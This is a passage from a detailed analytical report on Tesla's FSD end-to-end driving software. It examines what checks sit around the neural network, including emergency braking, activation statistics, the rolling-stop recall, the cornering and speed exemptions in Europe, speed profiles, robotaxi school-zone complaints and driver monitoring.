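Tesla was moving decisions into neural networks years before version 12. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla is migrating from programming logic to Neural Net for FSD* (2020) relayed a report from greentheonly that decisions such as who has the right of way were moving from C++ code to networks. This is consistent with the planner Tesla's engineers described in 2022, which combined networks with explicit checks. It also suggests that the change from coded to learned versions was more gradual than Tesla's claim about replacing 300,000 lines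 of code implies.

The most detailed public figures for the newer software come from greentheonly's analysis of versions 12 and 13, which Singh summarised in early 2025 in *Tesla’s FSD V13 Pushes HW4 Hardware Capabilities; End of Line for HW3?*. The computer has two main chips, node A and node B, and Singh describes node B as handling the end-to-end driving. The networks on node B grew from 2.3 gigabytes in version 12 to 7.5 in version 13, while those on node A stayed at about 2.3. Version 12.6, which Tesla made for the older HW3 computer, used 1.2 gigabytes on node A and 3.1 on node B. Versions 12.6 and 13.2 shared 135 networks.

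Each version ran at least 135 networks, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of "a single neural network". The driving network was one part of a larger collection, and the others could serve the display, parking, driver monitoring or emergency braking. Some may be pieces of one model that engineers split into separate files, so 135 files need not mean 135 independent functions. The total size of the networks differed so much between the two versions that the ones they shared are probably not the core of the driving network. The number and size of the shared networks don't show whether any of them can overrule it.

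In version 13, the two nodes held very different amounts of data, so node A cannot have held a full copy of everything on node B. This doesn't fit Elluswamy's remark in June 2026 that each chip holds a copy of the networks and that the copies cross-check each other. Tesla may have changed the arrangement since version 13, or Elluswamy may have simplified his description. Node A might also have held a smaller, separately trained driving network as a backup, which would be a better check on wrong decisions than an identical copy. However, greentheonly's figures can't show whether the 2.3 gigabytes on node A were a backup driver or a group of unrelated networks.

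These figures come from one analyst, as reported by a news site, and Tesla has not confirmed them. They are more trustworthy than his guesses about the files' purpose would be, because anyone else with root access could check a file's size. They cover only the networks, so they do not show how much conventional code remained.

Even a large amount of conventional code in version 12 would be weak evidence of a supervisory layer on city streets. Customers' cars still used hand-written software on highways until autumn 2024, so an early release should have contained a complete planner. Analysts would have to show that this code also ran on city streets and acted on the network's commands. Version 13 is a better place to look, because by then the car no longer needed the highway planner for ordinary driving, though some of its code may have remained.

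### What would prove a check on the network's output

No public firmware analysis of the end-to-end versions shows whether anything checks the driving network's commands. Published findings about version 12 and later describe the networks but not what happens between them and the steering and brakes, where such a check would take place.

To prove that a checker exists, an analyst would have to start at the program that sends steering and braking commands and trace them back to the network. Along the way, the analyst would have to find code that compares the network's request with a limit or rule and replaces any request that fails. The analyst would then have to show that this code runs in a customer's car, with any flag that controls it switched on.

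A difference between the request and the final command would not be enough to show a hard limit, because a controller may smooth a command for comfort. An analyst could test for a limit by feeding the code steadily larger requests on a test bench. If the requests for sideways acceleration are 2, 3, 4 and 5 meters per second squared and the code passes on 2, 3, 3 and 3, the output has levelled off at a fixed value, as it would under a hard limit. If the output kept rising, the code would be smoothing the requests or passing them along. The analyst would need a different test, with simulated obstacles, to show that a checker rejects dangerous paths the network has chosen.

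A learned checker would be harder to identify because its file would look like any other network's. The evidence would be in the code that uses its output, such as an instruction to discard the proposed path whenever the checker indicates a likely collision.

Proving that no checker exists would take more work, because the analyst would have to trace every route from the network to the wheels, including the electronics that run the steering and brakes, which can have their own limits. The result would hold only for the version examined, since Tesla's updates could add or remove a check within weeks.

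NHTSA could order Tesla to disclose which software may alter the driving network's commands and under what conditions, so it would not need to reverse-engineer the software. In 2023, it ordered Tesla to disclose under oath whether one hidden setting changed "vehicle control authority". Tesla could again ask NHTSA to keep the technical details confidential.

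## Emergency braking and fixed limits around the driving network

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the best-documented software in a Tesla that can act against the driving network. It brakes when it predicts an imminent collision, whether a human or the network is driving. Every new Tesla has it, even without a subscription to FSD (Supervised), as InsideEVs' *'The Car Stopped Itself'* points out. Simpler rules also determine when the network may start driving and when it must hand over control.

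### How emergency braking works

According to Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a chapter of the owner's manual, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The car monitors up to about 160 meters of its path for vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians.
2. If a collision seems likely, Forward Collision Warning sounds a chime and highlights the vehicle ahead in red on the display. It does not brake.
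3. If nobody reacts and the software considers the collision unavoidable, AEB applies the brakes.
4. AEB releases the brakes if the driver steers sharply, presses and releases the brake pedal or accelerates hard, or if the software no longer detects the object.

Waiting this long avoids some needless braking, but AEB often makes a crash less severe without preventing it. Suppose a car is heading for a stopped truck at 60 mph, and AEB begins to brake one second before the car would hit it, slowing the car at 9 meters per second squared (hard braking on a dry road). The car still hits the truck, but at about 34 mph and with a third of its original kinetic energy. Tesla gives no timing in the manual and warns drivers never to depend on the function.

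AEB works between about 3 and 124 mph. In 2023, Tesla widened this range and added limited braking in reverse, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla's Automatic Emergency Braking now works in reverse and at higher speeds*, which describes a new edition of the manual. AEB switches on whenever the car starts. A driver can turn it off for a single drive, but only while parked.

### The other active safety features

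Obstacle-Aware Acceleration cuts motor power, and sometimes brakes, when the car is moving below 10 mph and detects an object directly in its path. Tesla's example is a driver who presses hard on the accelerator in front of a closed garage door. The car still hits the door, but with less force. Multi-Collision Braking applies the brakes after a first impact has triggered an airbag or seat-belt tensioner, and can do so even if the driver has turned AEB off.

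Lane Departure Avoidance steers the car back into its lane, and an emergency version does so when leaving the lane could cause a collision. Side Collision Warning and Blind Spot Monitoring only alert the driver.

Less is known about which of these features can overrule the network. UN Regulation 171 requires a car with this kind of driver assistance to have emergency braking and forbids the assistance system to suppress it, but allows some suppression for steering. In Europe, AEB must therefore stay available while FSD drives, but Lane Departure Avoidance need not.

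Obstacle-Aware Acceleration might limit how hard the network can accelerate. Tesla's stated conditions for it are the gear, the speed and the presence of an object, and they don't require a driver to be pressing the accelerator. But Tesla does not confirm in the manual that the feature works while FSD is driving.

### What the activation counts show

In the Article 39 filing, Tesla compares AEB activations per million miles in North America from January to October 2025. Arterials are major through roads, urban collectors are busy streets within a town, and local access roads are mostly residential.

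| Road type | Manual driving | FSD engaged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 118.6 | 30.9 | 74% lower |
| Arterial | 176.0 | 34.4 | 80% lower |
| Urban collector | 231.2 | 44.1 | 81% lower |
| Local access | 343.8 | 55.9 | 84% lower |

Cars driving on FSD recorded 67,434 automatic emergency braking (AEB) activations in about 1.9 billion miles, roughly one every 28,000 miles. AEB therefore operates while FSD drives, and Tesla logs it. Tesla's manual also lists an AEB event among the things that switch FSD off. In each activation, AEB calculated that a collision was imminent, and the network had not done enough to keep it from triggering. The outputs of AEB and the network must therefore differ at least some of the time, as they should if AEB is a supervisory layer.

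Some of these 67,434 activations may have come just after a driver took over, though probably not all of them. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the preceding five seconds, but it does not say what rule it applied to AEB activations.

The size of the reduction is harder to interpret. Tesla treats every activation as a sign of real crash risk and concludes that FSD has fewer near misses, but it warns in the manual that AEB can brake inappropriately or fail to brake. The count would also be lower if drivers took over early or used FSD mostly on easier trips. If AEB and the network both miss an object, neither brakes, and the missing activation makes the figures look better.

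Tesla's collision data also suggest caution about using AEB activations to measure danger. On local access roads, AEB activations were 84% lower with FSD, the largest reduction of any road type, but major collisions were only 40% lower, the smallest. On arterials the reductions were 80% and 69%. If AEB activations tracked danger closely, the two measures should show a more similar pattern across road types. Part of the gap may come from crashes that AEB cannot prevent, such as another car hitting the Tesla from the side.

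Tesla trains the drivers in its European test fleet to intervene as little as possible. On local access roads, they recorded 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, or 683 per million miles, against 654 for European customers driving manually. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 481 to 941, but even the lower end would be a reduction of only about a quarter, compared with 84% in North America. On the three other road types, the test fleet's rates were at least 70% lower than the customers'. Early takeovers by drivers are therefore unlikely to explain the whole North American reduction.

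An outside check of Tesla's data would help. In Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), a spokesperson for the European Transport Safety Council said that Tesla should have a qualified university researcher do one. That criticism concerns safety comparisons and does little to weaken the narrower finding that AEB works while FSD drives, which would hold even if Tesla's counts were far off.

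### Whether emergency braking is independent

None of these counts shows that AEB has its own cameras, neural networks or computer. A backup is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the system it backs up. AEB and FSD both rely on the car's cameras, and Tesla warns in the manual that direct sunlight, heavy rain, fog and dirt can impair collision avoidance. If low sun keeps the driving network from detecting a truck, AEB may miss it as well.

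Before version 12, emergency braking and FSD shared their interpretation of the scene. In his 2023 keynote, Elluswamy said the predictions behind FSD also helped people driving manually. In his example, a driver ran a stop sign and nearly hit a red car, and the Tesla braked by itself. Braking for crossing traffic is difficult because the software must judge whether the other car will stop, which requires knowing about stop lines, traffic lights and lanes.

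A problem in one product could also affect the other. In late 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because of phantom emergency braking after a faulty FSD Beta update, according to The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD beta for rolling through stop signs*.

End-to-end driving may have made automatic emergency braking (AEB) more independent of the driving system. If AEB still uses separate networks to detect objects while the driving network works directly from video, the two could misread a scene in different ways. Greentheonly's figures for the network files don't show whether AEB still uses separate networks. Even if it does, the two systems would share cameras, and perhaps a computer and a power supply.

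### Starting, switching off and faults

The American edition of Tesla's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists fixed conditions for using FSD. Drivers can engage it at any speed below 85 mph. To start from Park, the car must detect a suitable driver with a buckled seat belt. The doors and trunk must be closed, the charging cable unplugged, and special modes such as Valet Mode switched off. A newer North American edition also requires the headlights to be set to On or Auto.

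According to the Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, drivers in the Netherlands must watch a tutorial and pass a quiz before using the system. They can engage it only below 140 km/h or the country's maximum speed limit.

The 85 mph figure looks like an engineering choice. In release notes reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD Beta v11.3.5 feature in update 2022.45.14*, Tesla listed Autopilot's top speed of 85 mph among the "temporary limitations" of its camera-based Tesla Vision system. But the American manual gives 85 mph only as the limit for switching FSD on, and doesn't cover what happens if traffic speeds up to 90 mph while the system is driving. In Europe, Regulation 171 forbids assistance above the country's maximum speed limit, even when the system is already driving.

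Several events switch FSD off automatically:

- the driver shifts out of Drive, unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat;
- someone opens a door or the trunk;
- the driver ignores repeated attention warnings;
- AEB activates;
- the system becomes unavailable, for example because something obscures a camera.

Tesla describes the driving network's output as steering and acceleration, so a decision to shut the system off because of a seat belt almost certainly comes from other code. The evidence is unusually good because owners can test most of these conditions themselves. The camera condition is less strict, since Tesla writes that a blocked camera may degrade performance "or, in some cases," make the feature unavailable.

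When the software can no longer steer, the driver must take the wheel at once. A chime sounds and the display shows "Take over immediately" or, in the Dutch edition, "Self-Driving is Aborting". Tesla says the car will make a controlled stop with its hazard lights on if the driver ignores the attention warnings, but it does not promise this after a steering fault.

Regulation 171 requires a system to end its assistance safely after a failure, reducing it gradually where that is safe. The driver then has to take over. Automatic emergency braking also relies on the driver, who has to steer once it has slowed the car, so neither arrangement would work in a driverless car.

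### The rolling-stop recall

Tesla used to write fixed rules for driving behavior as well. In October 2020, an update to FSD Beta introduced a function called "rolling stop", which let a car pass through an all-way stop without halting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which contains Tesla's own description of the defect, lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings.
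2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The 5.6 mph threshold is almost exactly 2.5 meters per second, a round number that an engineer would be likely to use in code. The threshold was fixed, but the safety of the maneuver also depended on detecting other road users correctly.

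Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars because a function that let them enter intersections without stopping may raise the risk of a collision. Tesla knew of no crashes. Musk said that "there were no safety issues" and that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the way was clear, according to Insurance Journal (2022). From early February, an over-the-air update disabled the function, and Tesla said later versions would keep it disabled.

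Engineers cannot switch off a rolling stop that the network has learned from human drivers. They have to retrain the network and measure how often the car still rolls through stops. Retraining changes weights that also govern other maneuvers, so they must test those for side effects.

Tesla could state in the 2022 recall that it had disabled the rolling-stop function. If the network has learned a behavior, Tesla can offer a regulator at most a low failure rate, unless it adds a rule outside the network. Tesla still warns in its current US manual that FSD may "in rare cases" not stop properly for a stop sign.

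### The cornering limit and exemption 4

Tesla asked not to follow Regulation 171's numerical limit on lateral acceleration, the sideways acceleration that passengers feel in a bend. This acceleration equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the curve, so doubling the speed quadruples it. In a turn with a radius of 15 meters, a car reaches 3 meters per second squared at about 24 km/h and 4 at about 28 km/h.

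The regulation's original 2024 text requires the system to keep the car from unintentionally crossing a lane marking, up to a lateral acceleration that the manufacturer specifies, which can be at most 3 meters per second squared for passenger cars. It also limits how abruptly lateral acceleration may change. Read literally, the 3 m/s² limit applies to the value a manufacturer may declare for lane keeping. Tesla treats it as a limit on how hard the car may corner, and in exemption 4 asks permission to "induce lateral acceleration values beyond those specified". Tesla's summary of the request doesn't give a new limit.

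Tesla argues that the rules prevent FSD from taking "intuitive and safe actions" that it has learned from its training data. To support the request, Tesla reports that between June and September 2025, FSD reached 3 meters per second squared or more 55 to 75% less often than manually driven Teslas did. It concludes that FSD "already rarely exceeds the regulatory threshold".

These events were more frequent than "rarely" suggests. Off the highway in North America, cars on FSD recorded about 81 million such events in 222.5 million miles, or one every 2.7 miles. Human drivers recorded one every 1.2 miles, and Tesla's European test fleet recorded one every 3.3 miles with FSD. Some events may be several readings from one turn, and a driver pressing the accelerator could cause others, but these are unlikely to account for all 81 million. FSD therefore had no working hard limit at 3 meters per second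 squared during that period, though a higher limit could exist.

Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), two RDW officials, accept part of Tesla's general argument in their presentation *ADAS L2 developments*. They write that end-to-end systems "sometimes cannot practically be bound by specific limits" and that traditional tests are hard to repeat with them. Even a simple numerical limit can be awkward to enforce in a bend. If a checker reduces the steering halfway through, the car runs wide and may leave its lane. The checker would have to slow the car before the bend, so it would need the planned path and not just the next steering command. A strict cap could also block an emergency swerve.

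These are reasons to design the limit carefully, with an exception for emergencies, but they don't rule one out, because software can calculate a safe cornering speed from a planned path. Regulation 171 itself calls for a system that can adjust its speed to the curve.

RDW relies on its tests and post-approval monitoring rather than a fixed limit. Gouweleeuw and Mostert add that the authority assesses how software updates affect the exemptions. Tests and monitoring can show that dangerous cornering is rare, but they cannot guarantee a maximum.

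The dispute over the lateral-acceleration limit predates end-to-end driving. In February 2021, an expert from AVERE, an electric-mobility association, proposed amending the lateral-acceleration provisions of UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment. The Netherlands opposed the proposal, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs. The Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's system five years later.

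### How firm each limit is

The hard limits with the most public evidence determine whether the network may drive at all. There is much less public evidence for fixed limits on how it drives. None of the functions below is a conditioning input; the clearest candidate for a conditioning input is the speed profile the driver selects.

| Function or limit | Kind | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
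| Automatic emergency braking | Separate layer beside the network, but no guaranteed bound because it depends on detection | Strong that it acts while FSD drives; weak that it is independent |
| Obstacle-Aware Acceleration | Separate function with a fixed speed range | Strong in manual driving; indirect with FSD |
| Seat-belt, door and gear conditions | Hard limit on whether FSD may drive | Strong, because Tesla documents them and owners can test them |
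| 85 mph in America; 140 km/h or the national limit in the Netherlands | Hard limit on starting FSD | Strong for starting; weaker for the top speed once FSD is driving, especially in America |
| FSD switching off after emergency braking | Fixed rule | Strong, because both the American and Dutch manuals state it |
| Rolling stop below 5.6 mph, 2020 to 2022 | Coded permission with a hard speed threshold | Strong, from the recall report |
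| Stopping at stop signs since version 12 | Learned behavior | Moderate, from Tesla's own descriptions |
| Cornering at 3 meters per second squared | Learned behavior with no hard limit at this value | Strong, from Tesla's counts; no public evidence about a higher limit |

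## Speed profiles and speed limits

Drivers who use FSD (Supervised) pick a speed profile, a named setting that changes how fast and how assertively the car drives. They used to be able to set a maximum speed as well, but Tesla has removed that option from its newer American cars. European regulators have pushed Tesla to impose a stricter maximum speed.

### From a maximum speed to a named style

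Tesla introduced the first profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive, in 2021 with FSD Beta 10.3. According to Not a Tesla App, they changed the car's following distance, acceleration and lane changes. Hand-written code still did much of the planning then, so a profile could work by changing a few numbers in the planner, such as the gap to the car ahead.

By April 2025, drivers could choose among three profiles, Chill, Standard and Hurry, and could also set a "Max Speed Offset". Tesla's manual for that month described the offset as a percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit if needed to match the flow of traffic. The software calculated a maximum speed from the detected limit, the profile and other factors such as surrounding traffic, and the driver could raise or lower it with a scroll wheel. Tesla wrote that this maximum "limits how fast Model S drives" but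 does not determine how quickly FSD drives. With a maximum of 44 mph, for example, a car on Chill might settle at 38 mph and a car on Hurry at 44 mph, but neither should exceed 44 mph.

Version 14 combined the speed profile and the speed offset into one control. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025) dates its release to 7 October 2025, when Tesla added Sloth below Chill. Build 2025.32.8.20 also had Mad Max, which drives faster than Hurry. Tesla wrote in its notes for that build, copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, that "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." The scroll wheel now changed the profile instead of setting a precise offset, so drivers could influence the maximum speed only through the profile.

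In January 2026 Tesla made Sloth the default for new users and defined all the profiles in the manual for the first time, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). In the August 2026 edition, Tesla defines them as follows:

- Sloth drives at or below the speed limit.
- Chill keeps to slower lanes and makes few lane changes.
- Standard drives at "normal speed" and adjusts to the flow of traffic.
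- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes.

Only the definition of Sloth mentions the speed limit. Tesla gives no number for the other four profiles, so a driver cannot learn from the manual how far above the limit Hurry or Mad Max may go. Tesla says the car also uses navigation data, historical data from other Teslas, posted limits and the speed of nearby vehicles to choose its speed. This edition of the manual describes no maximum-speed setting.

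SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal of the driver-set speed cap to July 2026. The version 14 notes suggest that Tesla began earlier by taking the speed offset off the scroll wheel, perhaps leaving it in a menu for some months. 0dev's *Tesla Confirms It Will Not Restore User-Defined FSD Maximum Speed Limits* reports that Elluswamy said the setting will not return, but this is weak evidence because the summary is anonymous.

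The settings available to a driver also depend on the car and the country. Tesla's August 2026 manual for Model S cars built from 2012 to 2020 still lists Chill, Standard and Hurry together with the offset. According to The Driven, Australian drivers received version 14 in June 2026 with Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry, but without Mad Max.

### Two ways a profile could work

A profile could act as a conditioning input, a hard limit, or both. For a conditioning input, engineers might label each training video by how briskly the human drove and feed the label to the network along with the images. The network would learn to associate "Hurry" with faster driving, and on the road the driver's chosen profile would replace the label. A car on Chill would rarely speed, because the drivers in the Chill videos rarely did.

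To build a hard limit, engineers would write code that adds the profile's margin to the recognized speed limit and reduces any faster command to that total. On a 45 mph road with a 10% margin, for example, the ceiling would be 49.5 mph.

If a speed profile is a conditioning input, occasional speeding is expected, and testers would have to compare how often and how far the car exceeds the limit on each profile. If the profile sets a hard limit and the car exceeds that ceiling even once, the code isn't working, the car has recognized the wrong speed limit, or the driver has pressed the accelerator. Outsiders can properly test for a hard limit only on Sloth, because Tesla hasn't published the other profiles' ceilings. For those, they could drive in traffic moving well above the speed limit and see whether the car repeatedly levels off at the same margin above it on different roads.

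On version 14.2.1, a Teslarati reviewer reported that the Hurry profile seemed to go no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways, and that switching from Mad Max to Hurry made the car brake abruptly. A speed ceiling that dropped below the car's current speed would cause this braking, but a neural network could also brake hard when its input changes suddenly. This was also only one driver's impression.

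The Brussels tests covered in Sinkewicz (2026), *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, do not establish whether the car's speed cap worked. The car averaged 44 km/h, so on some stretches it may have exceeded the 45 km/h that the driver's setting allowed. A working cap would have prevented this if the car had read the limit correctly. But if the car misread the limit as 50 km/h, it could have driven at 48 km/h without exceeding any cap.

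American police reports have the same weakness. In August 2026 the Parker Police Department stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver blamed FSD, according to SlashGear. If he was right and the car had read the limit correctly, the profile he was using did not cap its speed at 10 mph over the limit. But the police did not name the profile. They rejected his excuse because the driver is legally responsible either way.

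Tesla's descriptions fit a mixture of the two designs. In 2025 it described the maximum speed as a ceiling and the profile as a matter of "urgency", and it later wrote that the profile had "a stronger impact on behavior". Elluswamy did not name the profile among the network's inputs in his October 2025 talk, though his list may have been incomplete. Whatever the design, the maximum speed is not strictly a hard limit, because the software raises it to suit traffic. A car can therefore stay below the maximum and still exceed the posted limit.

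### Exemption 5 and the case for matching traffic

In exemption 5 of its Article 39 filing, Tesla asks European regulators to accept this kind of adjustment. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport regulator, describes the function more narrowly than Tesla does, saying that it adapts to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate.

This is separate from the margin that a European driver can set. Traficom reported that the margin went up to 50% in June 2026 and that the car kept adapting its speed to the situation rather than holding the higher speed continuously, as cruise control would. Tesla told the regulators that it included the margin because the system sometimes misidentifies the limit and would then drive too slowly, and because a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic.

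To support exemption 5, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected moments from the driving of its European engineering fleet, in what it calls Study 8. Each moment had to meet several conditions:

1. At least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction, ahead or behind.
2. A function called "vision max speed" had raised the car's current maximum above the "system-determined speed limit".
3. The car was on a city street or a controlled-access road, such as a motorway.
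4. The car was exceeding the system-determined limit.

The name "vision max speed" suggests a camera-based estimate of how fast the car should go. These terms are some of the better evidence that Tesla's software keeps an explicit maximum speed alongside the driving network's decisions, but they don't show whether code enforces that maximum or the network only receives it as an input.

Tesla removed the moments when the car or the traffic was moving at less than 25 km/h, which left 680. In 668 of these, or 98%, the car was travelling at or below the median speed of the surrounding traffic. In the other 12 it was slightly faster than the median but no faster than the fastest vehicle. In its summary of the evidence, however, Tesla states that the car was no faster than the fastest vehicle in 99.9% of cases, not 100%. The two figures would agree if the car had been the fastest in one of the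 28 removed moments, since 707 of 708 is 99.9%, but Tesla does not explain the difference.

Study 8 supports the claim that the car rarely drove faster than nearby traffic while its maximum speed was raised. It cannot show how often FSD speeds, because Tesla selected only moments when the car was above the recognized limit. Tesla also does not report by how much the car exceeded the limit. The sample includes no speeding on empty streets, where no traffic could justify it.

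The comparison with traffic is also easy to pass. If there is only one other vehicle, its speed is both the median and the maximum. A Tesla following it in the same lane cannot drive faster for long without hitting it, so the Tesla counts as matching traffic.

Tesla concludes that vision max speed "corrects for incorrect speed limit determination". To test this, it would have needed to compare the recognized limit with the real one. Suppose the car has recognized a limit of 80 km/h and is doing 115 in traffic moving at 118. If the real limit is 120, the function has corrected a mistake, but if it is 80, the car is speeding with the rest of the traffic. Study 8 counts both cases as successes. It also contains no collision data, so it does not test whether matching traffic is safer than keeping to the limit.

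Tesla's argument is strongest on fast roads, where a car much slower than the traffic forces others to brake or change lanes. In a town, the danger to a pedestrian depends mostly on the speed of the car that hits them. The European rules were nonetheless stricter on motorways than in towns. Traficom reported that the system could not exceed the 120 km/h maximum on Finnish motorways, while a 50% margin applied in a 30 km/h zone, allowing 45 km/h. A car at 45 km/h has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it has at 30.

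Traficom objected that the margin "also enables intentional speeding". Its specialist Jukka Juhola said that speeding is very common in Finland and could become just as common with the system. GoAuto's *Sweden opposes Tesla FSD technology* (2026) reports that a freedom-of-information request revealed a letter of 30 April 2026 from the Swedish Transport Administration to the EU's technical committee. The agency warned that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation, as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*. It recommended voting against approval unless Tesla removed the feature.

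The Swedish objection applies to exemption 5 as well as to the driver's setting. If traffic is already speeding, a car that matches its speed helps keep it fast, and the effect grows as more cars use the system. However, even a single car that obeys a misread limit of 50 km/h on a 100 km/h road is a hazard. Better recognition of limits would remove that hazard without a general permission to speed, but in its filing Tesla gives misread limits as a reason for that permission.

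### The 10% margin in Europe

Germany made its support conditional on limiting the driver's margin. On 6 October 2026 its transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced the agreement with Tesla that led to the 10% cap, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). RDW approved the change in November and wrote that it had checked how Tesla implemented it and how the system then behaved, and had found no adverse effect on driving.

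UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* and Playtech's *Tesla renunță la posibilitatea de a seta viteze cu 50% peste limită* calculate the top speeds allowed at common speed limits, multiplying the limit by 1.5 for the old margin and by 1.1 for the new one.

| Recognized limit | Highest speed with a 50% margin | Highest speed with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
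| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h |

The same rule would give 33 mph in an American 30 mph zone, but the commitment covers only cars with Hardware 4 or newer under the Dutch approval. Tesla has made no such commitment for American customers or its robotaxis.

On the fastest roads, the national maximum may limit the car's speed before the margin does. Tesla Mag calculates that a car on a French motorway with a 130 km/h limit could reach 143 km/h. If Tesla handled French motorways as Traficom says it handles Finnish ones, the car would not exceed 130 km/h.

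The 10% cap on the margin a driver can set above the speed limit is the clearest numerical bound on speed that Tesla has accepted since it moved to end-to-end driving. If the car misreads the limit in a 30 km/h zone as 50, it may still go up to 55. It is unclear whether the cap applies to vision max speed, since RDW describes the capped margin as one that the driver sets. RDW adds that other speed-related functions are now off by default, but does not name them. If vision max speed is one of them, the car will raise its own maximum only after the driver switches the function on. If it isn't, the system might exceed the limit by more than 10% even with the margin set to zero.

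Even on the strictest reading, the cap does not meet the Swedish request, because a driver can still set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 10%.

### Speeding robotaxis and the school-zone petition

A customer's choice of margin can't explain speeding in a robotaxi, and Tesla is responsible for whatever speed settings the cars use. Within days of the Austin launch in June 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about online videos of the service, including one of a speeding car, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025). Wccftech's *NHTSA Has Reportedly Approached Tesla As Its Robotaxis Violated Lane Discipline* describes a clip by the Tesla influencer Sawyer Merritt in which a robotaxi accelerates to 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. That is 17% over the limit and 2 mph more than a 10% margin would allow. Unless the car misread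 the limit, it had no working cap at the posted speed.

Tesla answered NHTSA's questions about the robotaxi program before the launch and asked the agency to keep the answers confidential, according to Fortune (2025). The public therefore cannot check what Tesla told the regulator about speed.

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a more specific complaint, a defect petition (a request from a member of the public for an investigation) alleging that Tesla's 2026 robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA opened a file, DP26010, on 9 October. *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency's one-page summary of the case, estimates the number of vehicles at 1,000, including both Model Ys and Cybercabs, and lists four incidents with no crashes, injuries or deaths.

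The evidence for the four incidents is limited. Three are social media reports included in the petition. NHTSA's table attributes the fourth to the agency's own complaint records, where the petition also has a number, so this incident may be the petition itself rather than a separate event. The vehicle count is also uncertain. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, calls it the first federal figure for the fleet's size but suspects that NHTSA counted cars registered in Texas, not all of which are in service. In June, community trackers had found only a few dozen active cars.

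School zones are hard for any software speed cap to handle because the legal limit changes with the time of day or with flashing lights. Suppose a 35 mph limit drops to 20 when children arrive. A car that misses the change could drive at 38.5 mph, nearly twice the legal speed, even if its software correctly caps its speed at 10% over the limit it recognizes. A car that recognizes the change could still speed if its network follows the traffic ahead and no code holds it back. A viewer can't tell from a video taken outside the car whether it failed to recognize the limit or failed to enforce it.

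Tesla's fixed-route tests in Europe provide a little evidence on the first problem. The system passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests and 3,471 of 3,539 tests with digital speed signs. But Tesla scored a test as passed if the supervising driver didn't have to take over. A driver might tolerate slight speeding, and the Cybercab has no driver to make that judgment. The results also come from supervised cars in European cities, so they are weak evidence of how a driverless car would perform in Texas.

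NHTSA has until 21 January 2027, 120 days after receiving the petition, to grant or deny it. It had not decided when La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) reported on the case on 19 October. If NHTSA grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which could end in a recall. If it denies the petition, it will close the file without penalties for Tesla.

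## Driver monitoring in customer cars

In a customer's car, the driver is supposed to catch the network's mistakes, such as a misread speed limit or a missed stop sign. But people who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to become less vigilant, which researchers call automation complacency. Tesla therefore monitors the driver with a cabin camera and a sensor in the steering. In its robotaxis, company employees have supervised the system.

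### What the camera and the steering wheel detect

The camera sits in the rear-view mirror, according to Tesla's *About Self-Driving*, a chapter of the Model Y manual. A neural network estimates where the driver is looking from eye gaze, head posture and other cues in the camera's images. For its European filing, Tesla recorded these estimates ten times a second and sorted them into regions such as the side mirrors, the side windows and the central screen. The camera can also detect a handheld device. A green indicator on the touchscreen shows when monitoring is active, and the driver cannot turn it off.

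The steering sensor measures torque, the turning force on the wheel, and not grip. A driver who rests both hands lightly on the wheel may therefore still get a prompt, as Cristovao notes in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y*. The sensor also cannot detect whether someone holding the wheel is reading a text message, but the camera is better at that. When the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms, the car relies on the steering sensor and periodically asks the driver to apply a slight turning force.

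Accounts conflict on whether camera monitoring works when the driver wears sunglasses. Digital Trends reported in 2026 that, according to Tesla's manual, monitoring will not activate if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, if the cabin is too dark or if something covers the lens. In its July 2026 Model Y manual, Tesla writes that the camera does not need full visibility of the eyes and that monitoring stays active with sunglasses. The two accounts may come from different editions of the manual. Even if the newer text is right, monitoring may be less accurate when the eyes are hidden, because the network has to rely more on head posture and a driver can fall asleep with their head upright.

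### From a warning to a week's suspension

That manual, an edition for Puerto Rico, describes the following sequence:

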